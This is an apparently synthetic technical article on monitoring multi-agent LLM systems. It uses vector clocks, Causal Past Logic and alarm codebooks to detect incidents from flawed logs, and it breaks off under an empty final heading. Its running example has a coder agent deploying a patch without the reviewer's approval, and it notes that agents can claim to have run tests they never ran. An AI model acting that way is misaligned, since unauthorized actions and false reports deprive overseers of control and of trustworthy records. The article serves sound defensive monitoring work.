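# Detecting incidents in multi-agent AI systems from incomplete, duplicated and out-of-order logs

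## What agent logs record and how the records go wrong

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that share the work on one task. Each agent is built around a large language model and repeatedly chooses and carries out a step, which can be querying its model, calling a tool such as a database or a deployment script, or messaging another agent. One request can set off dozens or hundreds of these steps. The operator rarely watches them happen and relies instead on a log, which contains whatever records the agents and their tools managed to send to a central collector. Incident detection means deciding from that log whether something happened that calls for a response. Logs have gaps, repeats, false entries and entries in the wrong order. Engineers dealt with the same problems in telephone networks, databases and cloud services long before AI agents existed.

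### How agents divide the work

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai et al., 2026) describes a system at IBM in which six agents answer an engineer's questions about a company's computer systems. An orchestrator agent splits a question up and delegates the parts to five specialists over the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Each agent publishes a short machine-readable card that lists its skills, the orchestrator sends it a task, and the agent returns messages and results. Agents use tools through a different protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

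A question about cloud costs passes through all six agents. A schema generation agent identifies the structure of the cost and monitoring data, a mapping agent matches the two, and a query agent writes the queries that fetch them. A visualization agent draws the charts, another agent recommends which monitoring data to keep, and the orchestrator assembles one reply. Specialists may also delegate further, work in parallel or go back and forth over a result, so nobody can know a run's full structure in advance.

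Agents pass requests among themselves, as ordinary web services do, but the content differs. *Agent System Operations* (2026) explains that calls between ordinary services mostly follow fixed formats, whereas agents generate their inputs and outputs as they go. In its refund example, a policy agent produces an intermediate output, a tool agent calls an interface, and a verifier agent checks the result. A log that lists only which component called which could look the same for a correct refund and a mistaken one.

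### Events, records, spans and traces

Here, an event is something that happened in a run, such as an agent sending a message or a tool starting, whether or not any software recorded it. A record is one log entry that reports an event. Much of the difficulty in detecting incidents comes from events that were never recorded and records of events that didn't happen.

Several of the tools below build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of software libraries for producing and sending monitoring data. Its basic unit for following a request is the span, which records one operation's start time, end time, status and some context (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, 2026). Spans from one run share a trace identifier, and most point to a parent, the operation that led to them. Together they form a trace, a tree with the whole run at the top and single model and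 tool calls further down. The traces in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) typically contain tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in one representative run. Besides model and tool calls, they include memory operations, delegations between agents, and decisions by guardrails, which are checks on what an agent may do.

A thorough log records a message between agents twice, once when it is sent and once when it is received. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) introduces llmmas-otel, a tool that does this. In the paper's demonstration, a planner makes one model call and sends the resulting plan to a coder, which makes a second call to produce the answer. The tool writes a send span and a receive span for the message. Both spans contain the two agents' names, a message identifier, the channel,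 a short preview, and a hash of the text, which helps match the spans without storing the whole message. The sender can also include the trace identifier in the message so that the receiver's span links back to the sender's trace. Across a network, the same information travels in standard W3C Trace Context headers, which *Traccia* (2026), a governance platform for AI systems, uses to keep parent–child links intact. If the header is lost, the receiver's work will usually appear as a separate trace.

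Agents from different makers need common names for what they log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies some, such as `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The monitoring vendor Honeycomb tells its customers to have the calling agent write the `invoke_agent` span and the called agent write its own spans under its own name, so that the two agents' work can be told apart. Under the conventions, an `invoke_agent` span must always name the operation and the model provider, but it must include a conversation identifier only if the software has one available. Message text is opt-in and carries a warning about sensitive information. A system can therefore follow the conventions and still produce a trace that shows a coding agent deployed something but not what the reviewer told that agent.

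Field names are also unsettled. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release. OpenTelemetry asks existing software not to switch versions by default, so two agents in one system may well use different names for the same field.

### Detecting an incident, naming the fault, finding the origin

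Suppose a planner agent P, a coder agent C and a reviewer agent R work under the rule "no deployment without approval", and C deploys a patch that R never approved. This is an incident, meaning a fault or unauthorized action whose effects call for a response. To detect it, the operator only has to establish that the patch was deployed and that R never approved it.

Identifying the fault, the underlying defect or wrong action that started the problem, requires more evidence. P may have left the rule out of the task, C may have had the rule and ignored it, or C may have mistaken a comment from R for an approval. Each fault needs a different repair, but all three produce the same alarm (a record raised when someone or something observes a visible effect) at the same moment, when the deployment starts.

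The origin step is the event at which the fault entered the run. If P forgot the rule, the origin step is P's first message, well before anything visibly went wrong. If C ignored the rule, it is the deployment call. If C misread the comment, people could reasonably disagree about whether the fault entered with R's wording or C's reading of it.

The three tasks need different evidence. Detection needs the deployment record and good grounds for believing that no approval exists. Naming the fault usually needs the text of the messages, and finding the origin step needs the links between agents. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a November 2026 survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues caution against treating such outputs as more and less detailed versions of one result, since they serve different purposes.

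### What the logs leave out by design

That survey compares logging methods on ten criteria, including whether a method records individual model and tool calls, communication between agents, inputs and results, and permissions. It finds that most methods record the model and tool calls of a single agent, but they record the links between agents much less consistently. Recording both ends of a handoff is not enough to close this gap, because the log must also preserve which agents took part and how their activities relate.

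Even fewer methods record what authorized an action than record ordinary inputs and outputs. An operator checking a rule about approvals wants that information. Without it, the operator has to infer from the messages that C had no permission because R sent no approval. This inference is only as reliable as the record of R's messages, and these methods cover links poorly.

The finding about links rests on the sixteen studies that the survey classes as primarily about logging. Those studies describe research methods, so a company's own logging may be better or worse. The survey's more general point, that evidence not captured during a run cannot be faithfully recovered afterwards, does not depend on the number of studies. Analysts can still guess at the missing evidence. Watson, one tool in the survey, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is a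 hypothesis about the run, and operators should keep it separate from the records.

### How records go wrong

A record is lost when an event happened but the logs have no record of it. The simplest cause is that no software was there to write one. Five of IBM's six agents load a recording library at start-up, but the schema generation agent does not, so its model and tool calls in the cost question above are missing from the agents' own logs. With llmmas-otel, the user marks the points in a workflow that the tool should record, and anything the user forgets to mark is not recorded. Probes outside the agent, in the network or the operating system, can catch activity that the agent's own software misses. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, these records carry less context, and somebody then has to work out which agent and which task they belong to.

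A crash can lose records that the software has already written or was about to write. A span includes an end time and a status, so it is complete only when the operation ends, and a process that dies halfway through a deployment may leave no span for it. Finished spans can be lost too, because they stay in memory until they are sent. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0*, which sets the rules for sending records to a collector, allows but does not require a sender to wait for outstanding acknowledgements during an orderly shutdown, and a crash leaves no time to wait.

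More records are lost in transit, some because the rules require it. When the receiver reports a permanent error, the sender must drop the data. When the receiver accepts only part of a request, it returns the number of spans it refused, and the sender must not retry the request. Receivers must also refuse oversized requests. The default limit is typically 4 MiB, which a hundred spans with a 50-kilobyte prompt in each would exceed, although OpenTelemetry recommends 64 MiB. Acknowledgements cover only one hop, so if records pass through an intermediate collector, the agent's software can receive an acknowledgement for records that never reach the final store.

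Such losses are clustered rather than scattered at random. The specification's worked example puts up to 100 spans in one request, more than the whole 64-span run mentioned above, so one refused request could remove a long stretch of a run and leave its neighbours intact. The sender should keep a count of what it dropped. An operator can learn from that count that events are missing, but not which ones.

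Operators also discard records on purpose, mostly to save money. Sampling keeps only a fraction of the spans or traces. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be present when a span opens because a sampler may need them, including the operation, provider and model. The outcome isn't available yet, so a sampler that decides at the start is about as likely to discard a failure as a success of the same kind. Traces can also be deleted after they are stored. One of the IBM agents recommends and applies policies for pruning stored traces, though it asks the user before applying a sampling policy. *Traccia* by default limits nesting to ten spans, one inside another, to guard against runaway recursion, but a long enough chain of delegation would also reach that limit.

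Duplicates arise when senders try to avoid losing records. If the connection drops before an acknowledgement comes back, the sender can't tell whether the record arrived, so it will typically send it again. If the first copy did arrive, the collector now holds two. OpenTelemetry describes resending at the risk of duplicates as a deliberate choice and the right tradeoff for monitoring data. In an agent log, however, two records of a deployment may mean one deployment or two. A call identifier resolves this ambiguity if the agent's software issues a new one for every call, including calls that repeat an earlier action. Two deployment records with the same identifier then refer to the same deployment. A later section covers the algorithms for removing duplicates.

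An agent's own account of its work can lead to a spurious record, which is a record of an event that did not happen. A language model can write "I ran the tests and they pass" without having run anything. A message log that contains this sentence is correct, because the agent did send it. The spurious record appears when a person or a program turns the sentence into an entry for a test run. A span from the software around the test tool is much better evidence, because the model does not write it. The span's status may still mislead. Honeycomb warns that an error in a child span may never reach the parent, so an operator who reads only the top of the trace finds no problem.

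Records arrive late for ordinary reasons. A sender that hits a temporary error waits before trying again, and waits longer after each further failure. An overloaded receiver can also signal senders to wait; a code sample in the transport specification uses 30 seconds. Senders may have several requests under way at once, so if the first fails and the next succeeds, later events arrive before earlier ones. A parent operation ends after the steps it waited for, so its span often arrives after theirs. Software that processes records as they arrive handles these delays with a watermark, an estimate of the time up to which all records have arrived.

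Clock errors can put records in the wrong order even when none arrive late. Each machine timestamps its records with its own clock, and no two clocks agree exactly. Timestamps from one machine can be compared with each other as long as nobody resets its clock. But if two machines' clocks differ by two seconds, a message can appear to have been received before it was sent.

Finally, logs may be complete and correct but mix records from several runs. In the IBM system each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. Siddharth and colleagues remark that passing the trace identifier with each A2A message would make this straightforward. Without a shared identifier, the operator has to match records by time and content, which gets hard when two requests overlap. If R reviews patches from two runs and approves only one, a wrong match can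 attach the approval to the other run and make an unauthorized deployment look approved.

### One deployment with approval and one without

The following sections use the same example, two short runs of P, C and R whose logs each contain several of these defects. In the first run, all three follow the rule. In the second, C deploys without approval, so no approval is sent or received, but everything else happens at the same times and the log has the same defects. R's clock is 2 seconds slow in both runs. Records reach the collector almost immediately, except for the one late record in the table.

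| Event | What happens | True time (s) | Collector, first run | Collector, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | P sends the task to C | 0.0 | time stamp 0.0 | same |
| c1 | C receives the task | 0.1 | time stamp 0.1 | same |
| c2 | C sends a patch to R | 5.0 | time stamp 5.0 | same |
| r1 | R receives the patch | 5.1 | time stamp 3.1 | same |
| r2 | R sends its approval | 9.0 | nothing, record lost | nothing, no such event |
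| c3 | C receives the approval | 9.1 | time stamp 9.1, arrives at 15.0 | nothing, no such event |
| c4 | C calls the deployment tool | 9.5 | two copies, time stamp 9.5, same call identifier | same |
| c5 | The result returns to C | 12.0 | time stamp 12.0 | same |

The operator in this example sees only the names and times of events. Just before 15.0, the logs of both runs, sorted by time stamp, read p1, c1, r1, c2, c4, c4, c5, with the same times. The two logs also match at every earlier moment. In them, R appears to receive the patch 1.9 seconds before C sends it. This is harmless and even useful, because a message cannot arrive before it is sent, so R's clock must be at least 1.9 seconds behind C's.

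Any method that uses only these logs, human or automatic, must therefore treat the two runs alike. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first run, and if it stays silent, it misses the incident in the second. Even if it decides at random, it raises an alarm with the same probability *q* in both runs, so its false-alarm rate *q* and its miss rate 1 − *q* always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The method should instead abstain and report that the records do not settle the question. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, applies a similar standard when it counts a case as unanswerable if the visible records fit several distinct causal origins.

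In the first run, the record of c3 arrives at 15.0 with a timestamp of 9.1. C's clock also stamped the deployment call, at 9.5, so R's slow clock doesn't affect the order, and the operator can tell that C received an approval before it deployed. If the record of c3 is genuine, R must have sent an approval, so the operator can infer r2 without a record of it. In the second run, no record of c3 arrives at 15.0. This is only weak evidence that C received no approval, because a record that is 6 seconds late in one run could be 60 seconds late in another. If the records of both r2 and c3 had been lost in the first run, the operator could not have told the two runs apart, however long they waited.

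Waiting for the late record can also leave an operator unable to stop an unauthorized deployment in time. In the table, the deployment starts at 9.5 and its result is back by 12.0, but the record showing that it was legitimate arrives 3 seconds after it finishes. To stop unauthorized deployments, an operator needs the answer at 9.5, so the record of c4 itself must show whether C had received a message from R. Either the identifier of the approval message or a vector clock would be enough. A vector clock is a list of event counts, one per agent, that travels with the messages and shows which earlier events could have influenced the call.

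## Theory of ordering events from several agents

When C called the deployment tool at 9.5, the logs of the approved and unapproved runs looked the same because they contained only names and timestamps. Research on distributed systems (groups of programs that exchange messages and share no exact clock) describes another label that software can attach to each event as it happens. With it, the operator can tell the two runs apart at 9.5 but can't see what R answered.

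### Happens-before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks at all. An event *a* happens before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if one of these conditions holds:

- *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
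- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. A process here is anything whose events come one after another, so an agent that makes several tool calls in parallel should count as several processes.

In the approved run, the eight events form one chain from p1 to c5. In the unapproved run, the chain splits after c2 into one branch to r1, where R receives the patch, and another to c4 and c5. R sends nothing after r1, so r1 is concurrent with the deployment, even though r1 happened 4.4 seconds earlier.

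Sorting by timestamp gets this order wrong because R's slow clock gives r1 an earlier timestamp than c2. An operator can correct the order because the log contains records of both the message's sending and its receipt. If either record were missing, the operator could not tell from the log that R's clock was slow.

Perfect clocks would fix the reversal, but a sorted log would still put all events in one sequence, even where happens-before doesn't determine their order. In the unapproved run, the sorted log shows R receiving the patch and then C deploying it, which looks like a review followed by a deployment. Happens-before is equally consistent with r1 falling before c4, between c4 and c5, or after c5.

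### A single counter

Lamport also gave a way to number events so that if one event happens before another, it has the lower number. Each process keeps a counter, increases it between events and attaches its value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message raises its counter above the number in the message, unless it is already higher. In the simplest version, a process adds one to its counter for every event, and when it receives a message, it sets the counter to the larger of the two numbers before adding one.

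If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the smaller number. In the example, c2 gets 3 and r1 gets 4, so R's slow clock no longer affects their order.

An event with a smaller number didn't necessarily happen before one with a larger number. In the unapproved run, r1 has number 4 and c5 has number 5, yet they are concurrent. Lamport explains that no numbering could avoid this, because concurrent events would all have to share the same number. Both c4 and c5 are concurrent with r1, so both would need r1's number, but their numbers must differ because c4 → c5.

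The counter does give the operator some evidence. C's counter goes from 3 on c2 to 7 on c4 in the approved run, and from 3 to 4 in the unapproved run. If every event adds exactly one, the jump to 7 means that something is missing from the log. The cause could be a message from R, a message from P, or three unrecorded steps by C itself.

### One counter per agent

Fidge (1988), in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, replaced the single number with a vector clock, which has one entry per process. Friedemann Mattern published the same idea at about the same time. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the usual rules:

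- For a local step, an agent adds one to its own entry.
- To send a message, it adds one to its own entry and attaches the whole list.
- On receiving a message, it adds one to its own entry. For every other entry, it keeps the larger of its own value and the value in the message.

All entries start at zero. For two different events *a* and *b*, if no entry of *a*'s list is larger than the matching entry of *b*'s, then *a* → *b*. If each list has an entry larger than the matching entry in the other, the events are concurrent. Unlike the single counter, the lists therefore show whether one event happened before the other or the two are concurrent. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes vector clocks as capturing happens-before exactly, but with much higher overhead.

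With the entries in the order [P, C, R], the two runs get these clocks:

| Event | Counter, approved run | Vector clock, approved run | Counter, unapproved run | Vector clock, unapproved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | [1,0,0] | 1 | [1,0,0] |
| c1 | 2 | [1,1,0] | 2 | [1,1,0] |
| c2 | 3 | [1,2,0] | 3 | [1,2,0] |
| r1 | 4 | [1,2,1] | 4 | [1,2,1] |
| r2 | 5 | [1,2,2] | no such event | no such event |
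| c3 | 6 | [1,3,2] | no such event | no such event |
| c4 | 7 | [1,4,2] | 4 | [1,3,0] |
| c5 | 8 | [1,5,2] | 5 | [1,4,0] |

At c3, for instance, C holds [1,2,0] and receives a message with [1,2,2]. It raises its own entry to 3 and copies R's entry, 2, from the message, which gives [1,3,2]. In the unapproved run, r1 has the larger R entry and c4 has the larger C entry, so the two are concurrent.

One entry is enough to test whether an event of one agent happened before an event of another. R's *k*-th event happened before c4 exactly when c4's R entry is at least *k*. The operator can therefore check whether R's second event came before the deployment even if the record of R's event is missing.

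Under Fidge's original rules, the entries are no longer counts of events, which matters for finding lost records. A process may raise its own entry by more than one per event, and a receiver normally sets the sender's entry to one more than the value received, to allow for travel time. For example, c4's R entry would be 3, although R acted only twice. Fidge's comparison test accounts for this and remains correct.

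To handle agents that appear partway through a run, Fidge suggests extending the list as needed and reading any missing entry as zero. This suits an orchestrator that creates specialist agents as it goes.

### Finding gaps by counting

Under the usual rules, the entry for an agent counts that agent's events that happened before the labeled event, plus the labeled event itself if it belongs to that agent. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) proves this as a step towards a result discussed below. A reader can therefore tell that events are missing if the log contains fewer distinct events from an agent than that agent's entry in any label.

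Suppose every record in the collector includes its event's vector clock. In the approved run, the record of c4, the deployment, arrives at about 9.5 with the clock [1,4,2]. The deployment was C's fourth event, but the collector has only two earlier records from C, so one is missing. The R entry is 2, which means R acted twice before the deployment. The collector has only r1, so one of R's records is missing too.

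The operator can also work out what C's missing third event was. C's list had a 0 for R at c2 and has a 2 at c4. Only receiving a message can raise another agent's entry, and c4 is a tool call, so the missing event must have been a receipt. P can't have passed the message on, because P's entry is still 1. The message therefore came directly from R, which sent it at its second event. The operator can infer all this at 9.5, even though the record of r2 never arrives and the record of c3 arrives more than five seconds later.

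In the unapproved run, c4 has [1,3,0]. C's count has no gap and R's entry is zero, so no message from R reached C before the deployment, either directly or through P. If the rule requires R to send its approval as a message, the operator can raise an alarm immediately. No method could tell the two runs apart by names and times, but their records now differ at the deployment.

The clock doesn't show whether R approved or refused, because a refusal sent at 9.0 would also have produced [1,4,2]. In the approved run, the operator therefore knows that R answered but still has to find out what the answer was.

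The counts also help identify duplicates. Both copies of the c4 record have a C entry of 4, so they describe the same event. If C had deployed twice, the second deployment would have a C entry of 5.

Counting reveals a lost record only if some surviving record comes after it in the happens-before order. If the collector lost r1 in the unapproved run, no remaining clock would show that R had done anything. Counting also can't reveal the loss of records at the end of a run, where crashes tend to cause losses. If an agent restarts with its counter at zero, later counts are misleading.

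Events that the software never counts leave no gap either. This probably applies to events in IBM's schema generation agent, which doesn't load the recording library. If such an agent also forwards messages without their clocks, an event before the forwarding and one after it can look concurrent even though the first influenced the second.

The trace headers described earlier don't fill this role because they pass on the identifiers of the run and the parent operation, but no counts. A span whose parent is missing from the log suggests a loss, but the loss of a span with no children can't be detected this way.

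### Causal Past Logic

An agent can also use this information itself before it acts. Bollig works with ZipperGen, a Python framework that takes one workflow written for all the agents and derives each agent's program from it. Each branch or loop in the workflow has an owner, the agent that decides which path to take. The owner decides by checking conditions written in Causal Past Logic (CPL), which adapts a logic that Sen and colleagues published in 2004 for monitoring distributed systems in general.

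A CPL formula can refer only to events that happened before the decision, which Bollig calls visible events. Its main building blocks are these:

- `@A.x` is the value of the variable *x* at agent A's latest visible event.
- `@A(φ)` means that the formula φ was true at that event.
- `Y φ` means that φ was true at the same agent's previous event.
- `φ S ψ`, read "φ since ψ", means that ψ was true at some event of that agent and φ has been true at every later one.

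The usual "and", "or" and "not" are available as well.

Bollig's running example resembles the deployment case. A test agent and a security agent check a patch, and a committer may merge it only if both have cleared it. The latest visible state of each checker must concern the patch now proposed, so a test result for an older version of the patch doesn't count. The tests must also have passed with no visible failure or restart since, and the security scan must meet a matching requirement.

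To apply the deployment rule, C could check that `@R.patch` equals its own patch and that `@R.verdict` equals "approved". This answers the question that the counts left open, because C receives R's verdict along with the count. In the unapproved run, no event of R is visible to C, so both comparisons are false and C doesn't deploy.

In CPL, a comparison that refers to an agent with no visible event is false, so its negation is true. If the programmer had written the condition as "R's verdict is not 'refused'", C could have deployed in the unapproved run, where R hadn't answered.

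To evaluate these formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock and two tables. One table holds the truth value of every part of every formula at the latest visible event of each agent. The other holds the values of the variables that appear in the formulas. The agent also keeps its own current variables and, while it processes an event, the truth values from its previous event. It attaches the clock and both tables to every message.

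A receiving agent compares each entry in the message's clock with its own. If the sender has a higher count for an agent, the receiver copies the sender's rows for that agent. Otherwise it keeps its own. It then updates the clock, applies the event to its own variables and evaluates the formulas. Messages can safely arrive out of order. If R sends two messages and the later one arrives first, the earlier one has no counts higher than the receiver's, so it can't overwrite anything.

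Bollig proves that the value an agent computes this way always equals the value the formula's definition gives when applied to the whole run. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the definitions, the update procedure and the main theorem, but not the finite tables that a real implementation uses.

The theorem is about what an agent could know, which can differ from what has happened. In one of Bollig's cases, the tests pass, a later check fails, and the message reporting the failure has not yet reached the committer when it decides. The condition holds, so the committer merges. A monitor that sorted all events by sending time would have blocked the merge. Someone tracing the origin of the bad merge needs to know both what the committer could know and the order in which events were sent, because the committer followed its rule and the merge was still a mistake.

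The monitor adds little overhead. For the code-review condition, with four participants, Bollig measured 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and 1.2 kilobytes of extra data per message. In another benchmark, the extra data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17.0 with 32. The timings exclude encoding and sending the messages.

Bollig also had a coding agent write CPL conditions from short descriptions, three times for each of two tasks. All six final versions gave the right results. In one attempt, the coding agent first placed "since" so that it ran over the wrong agent's history, and it found the mistake only through its own tests. None of these experiments involved lost messages or damaged records.

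### When records are missing

The theorem assumes that the monitor processes an event only after processing every event that happened before it. It also assumes that each message arrives with the clock and tables exactly as the sender attached them, and that an agent's monitor keeps its state from one event to the next.

The first assumption holds automatically while the agents are running, because each agent processes its own events as they occur. C never consults the collector, so the loss of r2's log record and the delay of c3's do not affect its decision. The guarantee would break if a crash erased an agent's tables or a channel removed them from messages.

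A message that never arrives does not break it, since the theorem treats the message as still in transit. The result can still be unwelcome. If R approves and then withdraws its approval, but the withdrawal is lost, C's condition stays true and C deploys.

An operator who runs the same monitor afterwards on the collected log is much worse off. Suppose that, just before 15.0, the operator replays the approved run and has the monitor compute the clocks from the available records. Without c3, the monitor counts the deployment as C's third event and finds no event of R before it. It therefore computes [1,3,0], the clock of the unapproved deployment, and reports a violation that did not happen.

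Clocks recorded when the events happen prevent this mistake. The record of c4 contains [1,4,2], so the replay software can detect that it has not yet processed all the preceding events and hold c4 back. But r2's record never arrives, so software that requires all the preceding events before processing c4 will wait forever.

The simplest remedy is to write C's tables into the record of c4 along with the clock. That record then contains the verdict that was available to C, so the operator doesn't need to replay anything. Where no such record exists, the monitor needs a way to give verdicts on incomplete records, which the section on matching algorithms covers.

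### Shared files and message boards

The results so far depend only on events and messages, so they also apply to AI agents. But they require that agents influence each other only through messages with a clock attached, and agents often communicate in other ways. For example, R might write "approved" in a shared file, and C might read it there. C's clock would still show a zero for R, so the operator would raise a false alarm.

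Lamport illustrated the same difficulty with a phone call. A person enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may order the second request before the first. No method that relies only on events inside the system can guarantee the right order, because the phone call took place outside it. One of Lamport's two solutions is to bring the missing information into the system by having the first person give the friend the first request's timestamp.

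For a shared file, this means storing the writer's clock with the contents and having each reader merge it as if it had come in a message. *Token Coherence* (2026), which simulates language-model agents working on shared documents, uses a simpler method by default, in which a central authority numbers each document's saved versions consecutively. According to the paper, this is enough to keep a single document safe, but full vector clocks may be necessary when changes to one document depend on another. This seems to apply to a message board with many threads.

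In *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026) prove that no monitor can report every case in which one operation finished before another began and never report a false one. They assume that processes run at any speed relative to each other and have no physical clock, and that the monitor can add its own steps in shared memory around each operation but can't record exactly when the operation starts or ends. The result holds even if the exact order of the monitor's own steps is known.

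The proof resembles the argument about the two deployment logs. Suppose the monitor records the start of C's read at 9.11 and the end of R's write at 9.14. It could have recorded the same times in two different cases. The write may have ended at 9.12, before the read began at 9.13, or the read may have begun at 9.12, while the write was still running, and the write ended at 9.13.

A designer can choose which kind of error a monitor makes when it reports that one operation finished before another started. If the monitor records each operation's start and end from outside, just before it starts and just after it ends, every ordering it reports is true, but it misses some. If it records them inside the operation, it misses none but reports some that are false. A wrapper around a file tool records from outside, so an operator can trust the orderings it reports.

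Rodríguez and colleagues study order in real time. A clock stored with the file can show whether C read what R wrote, which is a separate question about information flow. Their proof also assumes that there are no physical clocks, but agents' machines have them, though with some error.

### Timestamps with a known error

If an operator knows that a clock is never off by more than *e*, a timestamp *t* means that the event happened in the interval [*t* − *e*, *t* + *e*]. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture but reports no experiments, applies this to agent logs. Timestamps establish the order of two events only if their intervals don't overlap. Otherwise the operator has to infer the order from messages, logical clocks or links between spans.

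With *e* = 2 seconds, r1 falls between 1.1 and 5.1 and c2 between 3.0 and 7.0. The intervals overlap, so the order is correctly left undetermined. The deployment, c4, falls between 7.5 and 11.5, so R certainly received the patch before C deployed it. Vector clocks can't establish this order in the unapproved run, where the two events are concurrent.

The approval is harder to order relative to the deployment. If the record of r2 had survived, its timestamp would have been 7.0 and its interval 5.0 to 9.0, which overlaps with the deployment's. If both clocks have the same *e*, we can tell from two timestamps which event came first only when they are more than 2*e* apart, which is 4 seconds here.

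More accurate clocks shrink the intervals. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part I* (2026) reports that Google's database Spanner uses GPS and atomic clocks to keep the uncertainty to about 7 milliseconds. If that figure is *e*, events more than 14 milliseconds apart have a definite order, so every pair of events in the example could be ordered. Knowing the order still wouldn't show that the approval reached C, because R's message could have left at 9.0 and still been in transit at 9.5.

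The bound also has to be true. If the operator wrongly believed that both clocks were accurate to half a second, the intervals for r1 and c2 would no longer overlap, and the operator would place the receipt before the sending. That order is impossible, so the operator could tell that the bound was wrong. When no message connects two events, a false bound can give the wrong order without any warning.

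Knowledge about the clocks can be less formal than a measured bound. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025), which deals with logs of business processes such as parcel deliveries, derives a partial order from timestamps and what people know about how the clocks relate. Two events stay unordered if this information isn't enough to determine which came first.

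### Possible influence and actual cause

Happens-before means that one event could have influenced another. In the approved run, six events happened before the deployment, and the clocks don't show which of them influenced it. In the unapproved run, P may have left the rule out of the task it sent C, or C may have ignored the rule. In either case, P's message and C's earlier steps happened before the deployment, so we can't tell from the clocks which explanation is right.

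Clocks are better at ruling out causes than at confirming them. Mattern, in *Logical Time*, mentions alibis as an everyday use of time to reason about potential causality. An alibi clears a suspect who couldn't have reached the scene, but being able to reach it doesn't prove guilt. In the unapproved run, r1 can't have caused the deployment, because nothing R did on receiving the patch could have reached C before C deployed. This conclusion holds only if every channel between the two agents carries clocks. If they also shared a file without one, R could have influenced C through that file without the clocks recording it.

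Many of the events that could have influenced a language model's action may have had no effect on it. A long-running agent may have received hundreds of messages before it acts, and the happened-before relation places all of them before the action. If C's software had cut P's message from the model's prompt to save space, the deployment would have the same vector clock, although the model would never have seen the rule.

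## Theory of identifying a fault from lost and false alarms

Vector clocks narrow down which events could have led to the unapproved deployment, but they don't identify the fault. Operators of telephone and data networks had a similar problem. One broken component can set off hundreds of alarms because the devices that depend on it also malfunction. Some alarms never reach the operator, and some that do are false. Event correlation means inferring a few underlying faults from many alarms. The basic methods ignore the order of events and rely on knowing beforehand which alarms each fault raises.

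### Alarms as a code

Kliger, Yemini and colleagues (1995), in *A Coding Approach to Event Correlation*, treat a fault as a message and its alarms as the encoding of that message. Finding the fault is then a decoding problem, like recovering a text from a noisy radio signal. They begin with a table that has a 1 wherever a fault raises an alarm and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern for one fault is its code, and the codes together make up a codebook. Here is a small one with three faults and six alarms (fault C has nothing to do with the coder agent C):

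| Fault | Code for alarms 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 000000 |
| A | 111000 |
| B | 000111 |
| C | 110110 |

The operator writes down the received alarms in the same way and looks for the code nearest in Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two patterns differ.

Suppose fault A occurs and the record of alarm 3 goes missing, which leaves 110000. This differs from A's code in one position, from "no fault" and C in two, and from B in five. The nearest code is A, which is correct. If the record of alarm 2 also goes missing, the pattern becomes 100000. This differs from "no fault" in one position and from A in two, so the decoder treats alarm 1 as false and reports no fault.

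If the smallest distance between any two codes is *d*, choosing the nearest code always corrects up to ⌊(*d* − 1)/2⌋ errors (lost or spurious alarms), because the observed pattern is still closer to the true code than to any other. The smallest distance here is 3, so the codebook corrects one error.

A codebook with distance 3 can also detect any two errors, as Kliger and colleagues point out, but a decoder can't both correct every single error and detect every double error. One that corrects single errors decodes 100000 as "no fault" without warning. One that accepts only exact matches would abstain on 100000, but also on 110000, where the nearest code was right. The choice depends on how harmful a wrong diagnosis is compared with no diagnosis.

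A codebook also needs a code for "no fault", in which no alarms are raised. In the paper's main example, any two of the six faults differ in at least three of the six chosen alarms, and the paper claims that this codebook corrects any single error. However, one of the faults raises only two of the six alarms. If one of those two is lost, the result differs by one alarm from both that fault's code and the code for "no fault", so the codebook cannot correct the error.

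### Which extra alarms help

The three faults that could explain the unapproved deployment all raise the same alarm, so they have the same code and the distance between them is zero. Adding ten more alarms that respond to the deployment would leave the distance at zero. An alarm that goes off when the planner's task omits the rule would separate that fault from the other two, in which the coder ignored the rule or misread a comment.

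The same applies to the small codebook. Suppose the operator adds three alarms that A, B and C all raise. Every fault is now further from "no fault", so the operator is less likely to miss that something is wrong. But A and C still differ in only three positions, so two errors can still make the decoder choose the wrong fault. Suppose instead that A and B, but not C, raise two of the new alarms, and only C raises the third. There are still nine alarms, but the codes become 111000110, 000111110 and 110110001. The smallest distance rises to 5, so the decoder can correct any two errors.

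Kliger and colleagues use this to discard alarms. In their main example, three of the 20 alarms are enough to tell the six faults apart, but only if there are no errors. With six alarms, the faults can still be told apart after a single error, as discussed above. A program selects the alarms in advance, which makes decoding fast.

The tests used random subsets of a model of a satellite communications network with about 9,500 possible faults and 6,000 alarms. With up to 20% of alarms lost, the decoder was wrong less than 5% of the time when the smallest distance exceeded 3. This is good evidence that redundancy makes up for lost alarms when the codebook is right. The tests don't measure the effect of a wrong codebook, because they took the faults and the codebook from the same model.

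### Weighing lost alarms against false ones

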